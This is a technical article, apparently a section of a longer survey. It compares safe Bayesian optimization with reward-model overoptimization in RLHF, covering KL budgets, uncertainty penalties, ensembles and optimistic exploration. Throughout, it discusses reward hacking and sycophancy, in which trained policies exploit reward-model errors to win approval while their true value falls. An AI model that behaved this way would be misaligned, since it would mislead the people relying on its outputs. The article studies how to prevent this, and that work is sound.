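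The theorem states that if the agent's expected true value is at least V, the proxy must contain at least

(1/p) · [ V log₂(V/q) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − q)) ]

bits of information about the true reward. Here p is the highest average chance that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome. The number q is the average true value of expertly pursuing an unrelated goal, plus half its standard deviation.

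With V = 0.5 and q = 0.01, the bracket is 2.3 bits. If the agent has at most a one-in-a-million chance of achieving any particular outcome, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. Each comparison provides at most one bit, so people would have to make at least 2.3 million comparisons, almost eight times as many as in Aouad and colleagues' largest data set. The factor 1/p arises because any one good outcome may be unattainable, so the proxy has to identify many.

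The result depends on strong assumptions. The true values of different outcomes have to be independent, so learning that one outcome is bad provides no information about similar ones. Safe Bayesian optimization assumes the opposite, because it can certify an untested setting as safe only if neighbouring settings have similar effects. The outcomes also have to be hard to attain, but a stimulator can deliver any setting on its dial, so p is 1 and the theorem requires only 2.3 bits.

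Marklund and colleagues proved a second version that allows some generalization. Outcomes fall into known groups. All outcomes in a group have the same true value, and values are independent between groups. In this version, p is the best average chance of reaching any one group. They argue that this generalization barely helps with complex tasks, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. Whether it helps therefore depends on how broad the groups are. If a coding agent for a power company can almost always reach some outcome in the group "the grid keeps running normally", p is close to 1 and the information required is again a few bits. If the groups have to be much narrower, the requirement can still be enormous.

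Limiting the optimizer can avert the catastrophe. Marklund and colleagues proved that, in a finite version of the model and under a mild condition, the agent can do better than any uninformed policy even when its proxy has very little information. The result holds for some proxy and some penalty on moving away from uninformed behaviour. This matches the rise and fall in Gao and colleagues' experiments, but the theorem doesn't give the right penalty for an existing proxy.

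The theorem also doesn't cover an agent whose objective changes as it receives more feedback, which Marklund and colleagues leave as an open problem. That case includes safe Bayesian optimization with live ratings, but not a search that queries a saved approval model, because its objective is fixed.

### Matching the two problems

A stimulator and a language model both need protection from errors in a learned function, and the protections have similar parts. But a language model's bad responses during training usually harm nobody, so the main concern is the final policy, while safe exploration has to keep every trial safe.

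| Safe Bayesian optimization | Language-model training | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Safe seed | Reference policy | Every seed option is safe by assumption, but a reference policy can produce harmful outputs |
| Safe set | KL budget | The safe set excludes individual options, while the budget limits an average |
| Confidence bounds | Estimates of reward uncertainty | The bounds cover every option at once if the assumptions hold, which uncertainty estimates rarely guarantee |
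| Slope limit or kernel | Similarities learned by the reward model | Nobody has an agreed measure of distance between texts that predicts harm |
| Patient | Gold model, in experiments | A gold model has no judgement error by definition |

### Is a reference policy a safe seed?

The reference policy is usually the model before optimization. It may give a dangerous answer only once in a million responses, but an optimizer can make that answer common.

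The reference policy in a KL penalty is usually an imitation of people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that staying close to a good imitation doesn't guarantee staying close to the people it imitates. Suppose a trusted person never takes a certain action, but a model trained to imitate that person takes it 0.1% of the time because the data couldn't rule it out. A policy identical to the imitator has a KL divergence of zero from the imitator but an infinite divergence from the person.

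Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator in a situation that has never occurred before. Its data doesn't settle what the person would do there, so it assigns some probability to many kinds of behaviour, including simple plans for maximizing reward. An optimizer can then follow such a plan with only a small KL divergence from the imitator. The size of that divergence depends mainly on how short a description of the reward and the new situation can be. More training data raises the safe KL limit only extremely slowly, because simple new situations keep arising.

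Nobody can build the ideal imitator, so the theorem is at most a guide to real systems. When Cohen and colleagues trained a policy against the language model Mixtral-8x7B, they saw a milder version of the effect, which they describe as bad but not catastrophic. They propose instead an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain. This is closer to how a safe seed works, because a stimulator also returns to clinician-approved settings when it is uncertain.

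### Is a KL budget a safe set?

Unlike a safe set, a KL budget rules out only responses that the reference policy could never give. A policy can stay within the budget even if most of the time it gives a response that is very unlikely under the reference policy.

Suppose a particular harmful response has a probability of one in a million under the reference policy. A policy with a KL budget of 8 nats can give that response 63% of the time, and even a budget of 0.1 nats allows it 1.2% of the time. Best-of-8,192 also has a nominal KL of 8 nats, but it gives the response less than 0.9% of the time, because it can select the response only if it appears among the 8,192 candidates. Two optimizers with the same KL can therefore carry very different risks of producing a particular harmful output.

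A budget does limit the average rate of harm. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) uses a standard inequality to prove that

change in harm rate ≤ √(KL/2)

At a KL divergence of 0.02 nats, the rate can rise by at most 10 percentage points. At 8 nats the bound is 200 percentage points, which is uninformative because a rate can't rise by more than 100. Guaranteeing a rise of at most one point would require keeping the divergence to 0.0002 nats, too small for any useful optimization. The actual change may be far smaller than the bound, but we can't tell from the KL divergence alone.

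A limit on the probability ratio π(y)/π₀(y) is stricter. If the reference policy causes harm in 0.1% of its responses and no response can become more than 20 times as likely, the new policy causes harm in at most 2%. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang et al., 2026) chooses this limit from measured violations. The method runs the safe policy, records which outputs break the rules, and reweights the records to estimate the violation rate of policies with higher limits. It starts from the most cautious limit and raises it as long as the estimated rate, with an allowance for error, stays within the user's tolerance. It then enforces the limit by rejecting some of the optimized policy's outputs.

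This method is much closer to safe exploration than a fixed KL budget is, because the user sets a tolerance for violations and the program converts it into a limit on the policy. It doesn't need a correct model of the reward or the safety function. In tests on designing biological molecules, moderate limits improved the results by preventing wasted trials on infeasible designs. But the guarantee covers only the expected violation rate, so individual outputs can still break the rules, and it doesn't cover harms missing from the records.

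### Are uncertainty estimates confidence bounds?

Language-model researchers can estimate uncertainty about a reward, for example from disagreement among several reward models, but these estimates don't by themselves give bounds like SafeOpt's. The models may all overrate the same response because they learned from the same comparisons.

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) proves high-probability bounds with a separate term for "reward shift". This term covers both the gap between the learned and intended rewards and the extra error when the policy moves away from the reward model's training data. It plays the same role as d, the limit on a learned model's error in the transfer result. Someone still has to justify the term's size, and the bounds apply to a policy's average performance, not to each response.

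The lack of a slope limit for text is just as serious. "Take two tablets daily" and "take two tablets hourly" differ by one word, but the first can be good advice and the second fatal. If distance means the number of changed words, the slope limit has to be so large that knowing one answer is safe lets us certify almost none of the answers near it. We could instead measure distance between a neural network's internal representations of the texts, but then someone has to show that texts with similar representations are always similarly harmful.

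*BarrierSteer* (2026) presents a method that learns a safe region from a language model's internal states and steers responses towards it. The method may reduce harm considerably, but its developers state that it provides no worst-case guarantee. They have only finite data for an enormous number of possible states, and a state that the classifier labels safe can still lead to unsafe text, because later layers and the choice of words affect the result.

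### Is a gold model a person?

A gold model makes overoptimization measurable because it can score any number of responses easily and consistently. Human judges get tired, change their standards and miss harm that appears later. Aouad and colleagues added noise to the gold model's labels, but they drew it from the Bradley–Terry formula, so even the noisy labels fit the theory's assumptions exactly. The noise changed a third of the labels, but the errors were random, so more data could average them out.

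Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments leave out the mismatch between the labels and what people intend. They also warn that the results might not transfer to people because different reward models may have correlated errors. If the gold model and the proxy overrate the same responses, the gold score will keep rising while a person would see the quality fall.

The peak of a gold-score curve therefore isn't a safe stopping point for human approval, and even less so for true value. In the earlier sycophancy example, approval rose steadily while true value fell almost to zero, so a gold model that perfectly reproduced those raters' opinions would have shown no overoptimization.

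## Should the optimizer seek uncertainty or avoid it?

After two ratings of the stimulator, GP-UCB would have tried setting 8.5 next because its value was so uncertain, and SafeOpt would have excluded it for the same reason. Language-model training has the same conflict. A response unlike any that people have rated is the most informative to show them, but its predicted reward is also the most likely to be wrong.

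SafeOpt avoids the conflict by using the lower bound to decide whether an option is allowed and the upper bound to decide whether an allowed option is worth trying. In the earlier example, setting 3 was allowed because its lower bound of 4.1 cleared the threshold, and it was worth trying because its upper bound was 8.1. Using only lower bounds, the device would have stayed at setting 2, with its guaranteed 6.0, without ever testing whether setting 3 was better.

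Most language-model training does not use a safe set. Each response gets a single score, so uncertainty can only raise that score, lower it or leave it unchanged.

### One formula for the bonus and the penalty

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives a bonus and a penalty that differ only in sign. It starts from the usual training objective, average reward minus τ times the KL divergence from the reference policy. Here τ is 1/β, where β is the optimization pressure from earlier sections. The best policy weights each response by exp(r/τ), where r is its reward.

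Now suppose the reward model gives a distribution of possible rewards for each response instead of one number. For the optimistic version, Hahami and colleagues treat exp(r/τ) as the probability that a response is "optimal" and average it over the possible rewards. The policy then behaves as if the reward were

τ ln E[exp(r/τ)]

High rewards dominate the average of an exponential, so this effective reward is at least as high as the mean.

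For the pessimistic version, they imagine an adversary who replaces the reward distribution p with a worse one, Q, but pays τ times the KL divergence between them. The effective reward is the lowest total that the adversary can reach:

min over Q of { E_Q[r] + τ KL(Q‖p) } = −τ ln E[exp(−r/τ)]

If the possible rewards follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then E[exp(r/τ)] = exp(μ/τ + σ²/2τ²), and the two formulas become

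μ + σ²/(2τ) and μ − σ²/(2τ)

The adversary's best move in this case is to lower the mean by σ²/τ. This incurs a penalty of σ²/(2τ), so the net reduction is σ²/(2τ).

With τ = 0.5, the adjustment equals the variance. Suppose a novel response has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, and a familiar one has a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The last column assumes that the reference policy gives both responses equally often and gives no others:

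| Rule | Novel response | Familiar response | How often the trained policy gives the novel response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 6 | 4.54 | 95% |
| Mean only | 5 | 4.5 | 73% |
| Pessimistic | 4 | 4.46 | 28% |

The pessimistic score subtracts σ/(2τ) standard deviations from the mean, which is one for the novel response and 0.2 for the familiar one. Because this number varies between responses, the score is not a confidence bound. The novel response still has a 16% chance of being worth less than its pessimistic score of 4. A penalty also doesn't exclude any response, because a high enough mean can always outweigh it.

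The size of the adjustment also depends on Hahami and colleagues' choice to use the same τ for the adversary's cost and the policy's KL penalty. They do this for simplicity and acknowledge that the two values needn't be equal. Their formula gives designers a default so they don't have to tune a number, but the mathematics doesn't require that default.

If the reward distribution is correct and nobody will label the response, the policy should maximize mean reward minus the KL penalty, without adjusting for uncertainty. The optimistic formula adds its bonus whether or not anyone will learn from the result, so it is at best a rough substitute for the value of new information. The pessimistic formula makes sense if the distribution may be wrong.

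The optimizer should often avoid uncertainty, because it tends to select responses whose scores are too high by mistake. Suppose 100 responses are all worth 0, and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest score will typically be about 2.5. A perfect Bayesian model would have shrunk these scores towards 0, but ordinary reward models don't reliably do that. A penalty on uncertain scores is a crude substitute.

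### Ensembles

A standard reward model returns one number, so the uncertainty σ has to come from somewhere else. The usual approach is to train an ensemble of reward models on the same comparisons from different random starting points and use their disagreement as σ.

According to Hahami and colleagues, Coste and co-authors tested three ways to combine the scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. The pessimistic formula approaches the average when τ is very large and the lowest score when τ is very small. When the scores follow a normal distribution, it gives the average minus a multiple of the variance.

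The normal version can be badly wrong when the models' scores don't follow a normal distribution. Say eight of ten models give a response 6 points and two give it 1, so the average is 5. With τ = 5, the exact formula gives 4.52 and the normal version 4.56. With τ = 0.5, the exact formula gives 1.80, but the normal version gives 0.56, which is lower than any model's score. The variance estimate is also unreliable in small ensembles. With five members, its typical error is about 71%, and the penalty has the same relative error.

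Coste and co-authors found that the pessimistic rules reduced reward hacking, in which the policy exploits the reward model's errors. Eisenstein and co-authors reached similar conclusions in *Helping or Herding?*, but also found that all members of an ensemble can share the same failure. If every member overrates long answers by about the same amount, their disagreement is close to zero. Taking the lowest score sometimes did worse than taking the average when the ensemble was small or its members were too alike.

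In *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) checked whether reward models disagree more when the learned reward is wrong. They trained a language model against a 7-billion-parameter reward model and used a 13-billion-parameter gold model to measure the reward model's errors. In one of two tasks, summarizing posts, disagreement among three smaller reward models did not rise steadily with the error, and using five models didn't fix this.

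Their alternative needs only one reward model. Let e be the list of numbers in the network's last layer for a given response, just before it computes the score. The uncertainty is

b √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e), with M = λI + Σᵢ eᵢeᵢᵀ

where the sum covers the responses in the training data and b sets the scale. If 100 training responses all point in one direction with length 1, and λ is 1, a new response in that direction has an uncertainty of 0.1b. A response at right angles to them has an uncertainty of b. In both tasks, this measure rose with the reward model's error.

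Apart from its scale, this is the standard deviation of a Gaussian process with a linear kernel on those last-layer numbers. It therefore has the same limitation as the stimulator's surrogate. It measures how unusual a response is, and the raters' answers affect it only through the features the network has learned. The theorem behind it assumes an infinitely wide network and leaves an additional constant error. Zhang and colleagues drop this error because it doesn't affect comparisons between responses, but a safety guarantee would have to include it.

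### What uncertainty penalties achieved

Zhang and colleagues also found that a penalty can be too pessimistic if it is calculated separately for each response. Suppose one response is worth 5 + w and another 5 − w, where w is unknown but lies between −1 and 1. Considered separately, each response could be worth as little as 4, but a policy that gives each one half the time averages exactly 5, whatever w is. Their method, AdvPO, therefore looks for the single reward function that is worst for the policy as a whole. It also measures the policy's reward relative to a set of reference answers.

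On the summarization task, GPT-4 and human judges together preferred AdvPO's answers to those from ordinary training in 75% of comparisons and preferred the ordinary answers in 18%. When ordinary training also used the reference answers, AdvPO won 55% and lost 39%, so much of its advantage came from good reference answers rather than from pessimism. On a dialogue task, AdvPO won 31% of comparisons with ordinary training, lost 20%, and tied the rest.

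Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, trained a reward model to output a mean and a standard deviation for each response. They define uncertainty as the average overlap between a response's reward distribution and those of other responses, and subtract 10 times this overlap from the mean. They then trained a language model with 3 billion parameters and had GPT-4o-mini compare its answers with GPT-4o's:

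| Reward used in training | Highest win rate | Training step of the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 49.1% | 640 |
| Ensemble, average | 47.0% | 896 |
| Ensemble, lowest score | 50.3% | 896 |
| Ensemble, average minus variance | 47.8% | 896 |
| Mean minus overlap penalty | 54.7% | 960 |

The ensembles delayed the peak without raising it much. Their members disagreed about as much on familiar chat data as on unfamiliar material such as mathematics, legal questions and Japanese text, so this disagreement could hardly have steered the policy away from unfamiliar responses. But the overlap measure rose on unfamiliar data. With a penalty factor of 50 instead of 10, the policy failed to learn a stable strategy.

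The overlap measure has its own flaw. Its formula gives two reward distributions with standard deviations of 1 an overlap of 1 if their means are equal, but only 0.14 if their means differ by 4. A response with an absurdly high score can therefore get a much smaller penalty than an average one. The higher win rate suggests that this did not ruin training in the experiment, but a policy under stronger optimization pressure might exploit it.

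Two proposals from 2026 add less evidence than their summaries suggest. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a problem with a training method that scores a group of responses to the same prompt and reinforces those above the group's average. One greatly overrated response can distort this comparison. In the paper's example, a rambling answer gets 20 points and raises the average to 9, so a helpful answer with 8 points counts as below average. The paper uses prediction intervals to give uncertain scores less weight.

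Pan and colleagues report less reward hacking in their abstract, but their main results concern prediction. On the half of the test data where the model was most certain, it explained 54.3% of the variation in helpfulness ratings, compared with 52.7% for the best rival. They leave broader tests of online training to future work and warn that the intervals may become unreliable if the policy's responses differ greatly from the calibration data, which is when a penalty matters most.

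Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, divides an action's predicted value by a number that grows with uncertainty. In a small grid world with simulated annotators, this cut visits to deceptively rewarding traps by 93.6%. The average reward also fell, from 166 to 1.2. Singha expects this drop when the agent avoids the traps, but reaching the goal was worth 10 points, so it is unclear how often the agent got there. Another problem is that when an action's predicted value is negative, dividing it makes the action look better as uncertainty grows. A divisor of 2, for example, turns a value of −4 into a score of −2.

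### Penalizing rare responses

A designer can also be pessimistic without estimating the uncertainty of any particular response. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) treats a response's rarity under the reference policy as a warning sign. It assumes only that the reward model's mean squared error over the reference policy's responses is ε².

For any policy π, let its coverage coefficient C be the average of π(y)/π₀(y) over its own responses, where π₀ is the reference policy. (Its logarithm is the Rényi divergence from the previous section.) The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

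average reward error under π ≤ √(C ε²)

If ε is 0.1 and C is 25, the reward model can be wrong by up to 0.5 on average over the new policy's responses. Penalizing C therefore limits the damage from reward errors. Huang and colleagues write this chi-squared penalty as b(C − 1)/2, where b sets its strength.

The penalty changes how sharply training favours high scores. A KL penalty leads to weights that grow exponentially with the score r, but the chi-squared penalty leads to weights that grow in a straight line:

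π(y) = π₀(y) · max{0, (r(y) − c)/b}

where c is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the earlier example with the flawed judge, training with a KL coefficient of 0.1 raised the share of bad responses from 1% to 99.6%. With a chi-squared penalty and b = 0.1, it rises only to 10.9%. The two coefficients aren't on the same scale, and with b = 0.01 the bad responses take over completely, so someone still has to choose the strength well.

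Huang and colleagues prove how well any method can do in this setting. Compared with a policy whose coverage coefficient is C*, every algorithm must lose at least ¼√(C*ε²) on some problem. Best-of-N sampling can fall short of this standard because its one setting, N, has two effects. Ignoring constants and logarithms, its regret is at most

R C*/N + √(N ε²)

where R is the largest possible reward. More samples make it likelier that a good response is among the candidates, but they also give the reward model more chances to pick an overrated one. Even with the best N, the guaranteed regret shrinks only like ε^(2/3). An eightfold reduction in ε therefore cuts it fourfold, while it would cut the theoretical minimum eightfold.

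The InferenceTimePessimism algorithm samples N responses, uses them to estimate c, and accepts or rejects candidates so that the output approximately follows the straight-line formula. With b = ε/√C*, its regret is within a constant factor of the theoretical minimum. Additional samples cannot push its regret above the bound, because b controls how cautious the algorithm is and N only has to be large enough.

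This optimality depends on the kind of coverage. Best-of-N also attains nearly the best rate when the largest ratio π*(y)/π₀(y) is small, where π* is the comparison policy, but the chi-squared method needs only the average ratio to be small. To choose b optimally, a user must know both C* and ε, and ε must measure the gap to true value. An estimate of ε from held-out human ratings would leave out judgement error.

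The experiments used mathematics and chemistry questions with checkable answers. With the weakest reward model, choosing the highest-scoring of 8,192 answers to school mathematics problems (best-of-N) lowered accuracy by 5.6% compared with the reference policy, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%, within the margin of error. With the strongest reward model, best-of-N raised accuracy slightly more than the pessimistic method, by 13.1% against 12.4%. Many of the differences were not statistically significant. The comparison also favoured the pessimistic method, because Huang and colleagues reported its results for the best value of b but kept N fixed at 8,192.

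Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), reach the same penalty from a different starting point. They call a reward a proxy if it correlates with true value over the behaviour of the reference policy, and they define reward hacking as optimizing the proxy until true value falls below the reference policy's level. If the correlation is ρ and a policy raises the proxy by g standard deviations, then true value rises by at least

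(g − √((1 − ρ²)(C − 1))) / ρ

standard deviations. With ρ = 0.6 and g = 2, a policy with C = 5 is sure to improve true value by at least 0.67 standard deviations. At C = 10, the lower limit is −0.67, so the same gain in the proxy could hide a loss. The correlation describes the reference policy's behaviour, and nothing ensures that it survives optimization. The term with C allows for its breakdown.

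### Optimism when people keep answering

The case for optimism depends on learning from the next answer. Suppose the novel response has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, and the familiar one is worth exactly 4.5. If one trial would reveal the novel response's true worth, the optimizer could then keep whichever response was better. The expected value of later choices would be 5.20, compared with 5 for always using the novel response and 4.5 for always using the familiar one. A pessimistic optimizer would choose the familiar response and not learn whether the novel one was better.

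In online RLHF, people compare new responses in every round, and the program updates the reward model and the policy after each comparison. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) studies optimistic versions of this process, in which the program looks for a reward function that fits the comparisons so far and gives a high reward to the best policy. It then trains the policy on that function.

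Exploration is harder with comparisons than with ratings, because the optimizer has to choose the right pair to compare. Li and Yan give an example with three responses, worth 1, 0 and 0. An existing method draws both responses in each comparison from the current policy. If early comparisons miss the best response, the method remains uncertain how the two worthless ones compare with it, so optimism gives them high scores. The method then keeps comparing the worthless responses with each other, which doesn't reduce that uncertainty. Li and Yan prove that there is at least a 16% chance that the policy loses at least half a point per round for exponentially many rounds. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and τ is 0.1, that is about 11,000 rounds.

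Comparing each new response with one from a fixed reference policy can fail too. If the reference response is terrible, almost anything beats it, and the answers don't show which of two good responses is better. Li and Yan therefore take one response from the current policy and the other from the previous round's policy, which improves as training goes on. They prove that cumulative regret, including the KL penalty, grows like

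κ^τ T^((τ+1)/(τ+2))

multiplied by a polynomial in the number of responses, the reward range and log T. Here κ measures how strongly the reference policy can favour a much worse response over a better one. With τ = 0.02, a typical value for language models, the exponent of T is 0.505, so regret grows almost like √T. With τ = 0.5, the exponent is 0.6, and halving the average regret takes nearly six times as many rounds. The earlier methods have a √T bound, but its constants can grow exponentially with the reward range divided by τ.

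The theorem assumes that a fresh human comparison arrives in every round and follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly. It covers only a fixed list of responses with no prompts, and the program can't generalize from one response to similar ones. The general bound grows with the square of the number of responses. With 1,000 responses and a constant of 1, it would exceed the largest possible loss until about 30 trillion rounds had passed. The result is useful for deciding which responses to compare, but it doesn't show that optimistic training is efficient for real text.

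### When each rule makes sense

Optimism pays only if someone observes the result and the optimizer can still change course. Whether it is acceptable depends on what happens when the guess is bad:

| Situation | Reasonable treatment of uncertainty |
|---|---|
| New labels arrive, and a bad trial does no harm | Favour uncertain options that could turn out to be the best |
| New labels arrive, but a bad trial can do harm | Exclude options that fail a lower bound, then explore among the rest |
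| No new labels arrive | Penalize uncertainty, or stay close to well-tested options |

The novel option shows why the middle row needs a separate rule. With a safety threshold of 4 and a multiplier of 2, the novel option's lower bound is 3, so SafeOpt would exclude it no matter how valuable the information from trying it might be. SafeOpt would allow the familiar option, whose lower bound is 4.1.

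One project can need different rules at different stages. A company might use optimism to choose which draft answers its raters compare and pessimism to choose the model it releases. SafeOpt similarly explores uncertain settings during the search, then recommends the one with the highest lower bound. The same answer can also belong in different rows of the table, depending on who reads it. A trained rater can read dangerous medical advice without being harmed, but a chatbot user might follow it.

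Both the bonus and the penalty depend on an informative uncertainty estimate. If the models in an ensemble disagree no more about Japanese legal text than about familiar chat, a bonus won't direct raters to the legal text, where their answers are needed, and a penalty won't keep the policy away from it. Before using either, developers can label a sample of the optimized policy's responses and check whether the reward model's largest errors occur where its uncertainty is highest. With a stimulator, that check would require trying the doubtful settings.

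### Errors with low uncertainty

All these penalties assume, as Singha states, that the expected size of the reward error is at most some increasing function of the uncertainty. Suppose this fails for a third response, which is really worth 1 but to which the reward model gives a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 0.1. With τ = 0.5, its optimistic score is 6.01 and its pessimistic score is 5.99. The corresponding scores are 6 and 4 for the novel response and 4.54 and 4.46 for the familiar one, so both rules choose the third response, which is the worst of the three.

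An ensemble has the same blind spot, because disagreement between its members measures only the parts of their errors that they don't share. To offset a shared error of 5 points at τ = 0.5, the members' scores would need a standard deviation of at least 2.2, but a shared error does not itself make the scores differ.

A chi-squared penalty gives some protection because it limits rare responses even when the reward model's uncertainty about them is low. In the example with the flawed judge, it held the bad responses to 10.9% of the output, but this was still almost eleven times their original share, so training made the policy worse. The penalty also does nothing about overrated responses that are already common.

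Live feedback can correct the reward model, but only slowly when the model's uncertainty is too low. Suppose people's ratings of the third response have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. By the Gaussian process formulas, it would take 43 ratings to bring the predicted mean below 4.5. If the model's initial standard deviation for that response had been 1, a single typical rating would have been enough.

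If the raters overlook the harm and give the response a 6, their ratings match the model's prediction. Each new rating then reduces the standard deviation further, and the optimistic and pessimistic scores both move closer to 6.
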